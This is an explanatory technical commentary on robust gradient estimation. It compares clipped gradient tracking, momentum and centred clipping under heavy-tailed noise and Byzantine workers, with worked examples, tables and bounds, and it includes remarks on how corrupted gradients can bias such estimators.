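The published version has a new title and puts the tracking method first, while the preprint began with medians of several gradients. The main claim about clipping and momentum is unchanged. *Robust Gradient Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Noise*, an earlier paper, had already argued that momentum is not the best way to estimate a gradient under heavy-tailed noise.

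The preprint's first experiment estimated a fixed ten-entry vector from 1,000 noisy copies. The noise came from symmetric stable distributions, which range from the normal distribution to ones with tails so heavy that they have no mean. As the tails grew heavier, momentum became inaccurate, but both kinds of clipping remained accurate. Symmetric noise favours a median, because the noisy copies are centred on the true value. The experiment therefore could not show the bias that skewed gradients cause.

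The second experiment minimised ½‖w‖² using gradients whose noise had infinite variance. Three of the methods computed five gradients per step and took their mean, coordinate-wise median or geometric median. The other three, the two trackers and ordinary gradient clipping, used one gradient per step. The two median methods reached the lowest loss, but they used five times as much data per step as the single-gradient methods. The mean did not converge, and it diverged immediately when the noise grew with w. Among the trackers, per-coordinate clipping did better when the noise was independent across coordinates, and whole-vector clipping did better otherwise.

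Both trackers ended with a much lower loss than ordinary clipping, but the settings may explain part of the gap. Ordinary clipping allowed gradients up to a length of 50 and gave each a weight of 0.1 in a running average, so one outlier could move the average by about 5, while the trackers' limit was 1.

The language experiments trained three transformers, the type of network behind current language models:

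| Task | Whole-vector clipping compared with momentum |
|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text | Lower training loss |
| WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles | Lower training loss |
| SQuAD, questions about short passages | About the same |

Whole-vector clipping did worse than Adam and, on WikiText-2, worse than ordinary gradient clipping. Schaipp and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method but left the radius at 0.1, so a better radius might narrow these gaps.

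Per-coordinate clipping did worse on all three tasks. Schaipp and colleagues suggest this happened because the noise in different coordinates was not independent. The radius of 0.1 is another possible cause, because it is large for a single entry of a gradient with millions of entries. If most entries differed from their estimates by less than that, the update copied those entries from the latest gradient without averaging.

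Another test kept a language model's parameters at their starting values and measured how closely each method estimated the gradient over the whole dataset. Per-coordinate clipping improved fastest at first, followed by whole-vector clipping, but momentum ended with the smallest error. This would be expected if the gradients were skewed, since the target was a mean. Schaipp and colleagues argue that early speed matters more in training, where the target moves after every step.

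The head start was largest with the largest batches, which the paper presents as evidence that bigger batches do not remove the need for robustness. But bigger batches also make the gradients less noisy and therefore closer to the estimate, so an update with a fixed radius covers a larger fraction of the distance in one step, while momentum covers the same fraction at any distance.

### Between the median and the mean

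The tracked estimate approaches the median only if the radius is small compared with the spread of the gradients. Suppose two thirds of the gradients for one parameter are −1 and one third are +5, in random order. The median is −1 and the mean is 1. The table shows the long-run behaviour of the estimate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping, τ = 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.14 |
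| Clipping, τ = 1 | −0.06 | 1.27 |
| Clipping, τ = 2 | 0.47 | 1.86 |
| Clipping, τ = 3 | 0.71 | 2.19 |
| Clipping, τ = 6 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A larger radius moves the average estimate from the median towards the mean but also makes the estimate noisier. At τ = 6 the estimate is just the latest gradient. Momentum reaches the same average with less than a quarter of the noise, so a large radius is a poor way to avoid the median's bias.

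### Clipping the gradient itself

Most training programs that use clipping limit the length of the gradient itself to c, rather than the length of its difference from an estimate. Schaipp and colleagues point out that this is the tracking rule with the estimate reset to zero before every step.

The reset greatly changes the result. If the gradients for a parameter are 9, 10 and 11 and the limit is 1, ordinary clipping turns all three into 1. A tracker with τ = 1 climbs to about 10 and stays there. Adding momentum to ordinary clipping does not recover the lost length, because it only averages the shortened gradients.

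If the limit is below the length of every gradient, ordinary clipping gives them all the same length, so their average is zero exactly when their unit vectors sum to zero. The geometric median is zero under the same condition. Training with a very low limit therefore settles where training with the geometric median of individual gradients would, although the updates along the way differ.

The three workers with losses ½(w − a)², where a is 1, 1 and −5, illustrate this. Training with the mean settled at w = −1 and training with the median at w = 1. If the server clips each gradient to a length of at most c and averages the results, training settles at

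$$w=1-\frac c2\qquad\text{for }0<c\le 4$$

A clipping limit c close to zero gives the same result as the median, and a limit of 4 gives the same result as the mean. Clipping gradients to keep training stable may therefore also reduce the influence of unusual data, by an amount that depends on c.

### Centred clipping across workers

Centred clipping, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the clipped difference to all the workers at once. The server:

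1. starts with v equal to the previous round's result;
2. computes each worker's difference from v and shortens it to at most τ;
3. adds the average of the shortened differences to v.

$$v\leftarrow v+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-v\|}\right)(g_i-v)$$

The server does the last two steps once by default, but it can repeat them. The computation grows as md. Each pass lets f Byzantine workers move the result by at most fτ/m.

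Schaipp and colleagues describe centred clipping as an estimate of the geometric median across workers. This description is accurate when the radius τ is small. If the server repeats the steps until v stops moving, the result satisfies the same equation as the smoothed geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues, with τ in place of their ν. Pillutla and colleagues set ν to about 10⁻⁶, which gives a median in practice. Centred clipping normally uses a radius comparable to the workers' spread or larger, so its result is closer to the mean. This probably explains why it kept the rare classes that both medians lost in the MNIST experiments.

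A rough calculation indicates how large the radius should be. Let ρ² again be the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and suppose that v starts near the honest mean. Shortening the longest honest differences shifts the result by at most about ρ²/τ, while the Byzantine workers shift it by at most fτ/m. The sum of the two is smallest at

$$\tau=\rho\sqrt{\frac mf}$$

where it equals 2ρ√(f/m). The squared error is then about 4(f/m)ρ², so it shrinks to zero with the Byzantine share, which neither median's worst-case error does.

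The theorem that Karimireddy and colleagues prove has the same form but a much larger constant. If at most 10% of the workers are Byzantine, then after l passes from a starting point v_0,

$$\mathbb E\,\|v_l-\bar g\|^2\;\le\;3\left(9.7\,\frac fm\right)^{l}\mathbb E\,\|v_0-\bar g\|^2+4000\,\frac fm\,\rho^2$$

The first term, the effect of a bad starting point, halves in each pass with 5% Byzantine workers but falls by only 3% per pass with 10%. If the starting point is within about ρ of the honest mean, one pass is enough. The previous round's result is likely to be that close when the workers send momentum, because their running averages change slowly.

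The constant of 4,000 makes the guarantee for centred clipping very weak. With 5% Byzantine workers, it allows an error of 14ρ, whereas the triangle-inequality bound for the geometric median allows about 1.5ρ. Centred clipping has the stronger guarantee only when fewer than about one worker in 2,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant or the 10% limit, and the rough calculation suggests that a much smaller constant is possible.

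They also tested radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five passes on CIFAR-10, and accuracy was stable across all settings. But a radius of 1,000 probably exceeded nearly every difference between workers, which would have made the rule identical to the mean. The attacks did not rely on enormous vectors, but with that radius and 25 workers, a worker that sent one could have moved the result by 40 in a single round.

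Centred clipping also works with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the shortened differences. As with robust federated aggregation, the server then cannot check that each worker kept its difference within the limit.

### When the model moves

The estimate lags behind the median because the parameters change, and the median with them, before the estimate has incorporated a gradient. With a small radius, the estimate averages over many steps, which reduces noise but increases this lag.

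Suppose the true median moves by 0.001r per step in a steady direction, where r is the typical distance of a gradient from the centre. If the noise is spread over many directions, the errors are roughly as follows.

| Radius τ | Lag behind the median | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002r | 0.58r | 0.03r |
| 0.005r | 0.20r | 0.05r |
| 0.016r | 0.06r | 0.09r |
| 0.1r | 0.01r | 0.22r |

The combined error is smallest near τ = 0.016r. At 0.001r or below, the estimate never catches up.

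Under such steady conditions, clipping behaves almost exactly like momentum that gives each new gradient a weight of τ/r. But if the true gradient suddenly jumps by 10r, momentum with β = 0.9 comes within r of the new value in 22 steps, while clipping with τ = 0.1r needs at least 90 because it initially treats the new gradients as outliers. This protects the estimate from a corrupted batch, but it also delays the response to real changes, such as a new kind of training data.

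The right radius changes too, because r does. If the gradients become much less noisy, a fixed radius stops clipping and the estimate no longer depends on earlier gradients. If they become noisier, the same radius makes the estimate slower to respond. Merad and Gaïffas (2024), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, instead set the clipping limit from rolling quantiles of recent gradient lengths. For non-convex losses, they prove that the parameters end up concentrated near points where the gradient is small. This limit adapts to the noise, but an attacker can also influence it. If the limit is the 90th percentile of recent lengths, an attacker who controls more than 10% of them can raise it at will.

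### Influence spread over time

The radius limits how far one gradient can move the estimate, but it does not limit that gradient's total effect on the model in the same way. A push of length τ stays in the estimate until later gradients undo it. With the same kind of noise as before, each honest gradient removes a share τ/r of the displacement, so the push lasts for about r/τ steps. Over that time it moves the parameters by a total of about

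$$\eta\,\tau\cdot\frac r\tau=\eta\,r$$

Whatever the radius τ, an outlier of any size ends up with about as much influence as an honest gradient of typical length. A smaller τ only spreads that influence over more steps.

An attacker who controls a steady share of the stream can permanently bias the median estimate. If 10% of the gradients are corrupted and all push the same way, the estimate eventually settles about 0.11r away from its uncorrupted value, even with a very small radius. When the true gradient is shorter than that, as it may be late in training, the attacker can reverse the update. Sending the corrupted gradients one after another can do more harm, because once the estimate is several times r away from the median, it can move back by at most τ per step.

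The tracker also treats each mini-batch as one input, so poisoned examples scattered over all the batches can get past it, just as they can get past a median over workers.

Centred clipping stores its previous result, but this does not protect it from small shifts that repeat in every round. It stores only the combined vector, not which worker sent what, so Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem about methods that do not use workers' identities still applies unless the workers send momentum.
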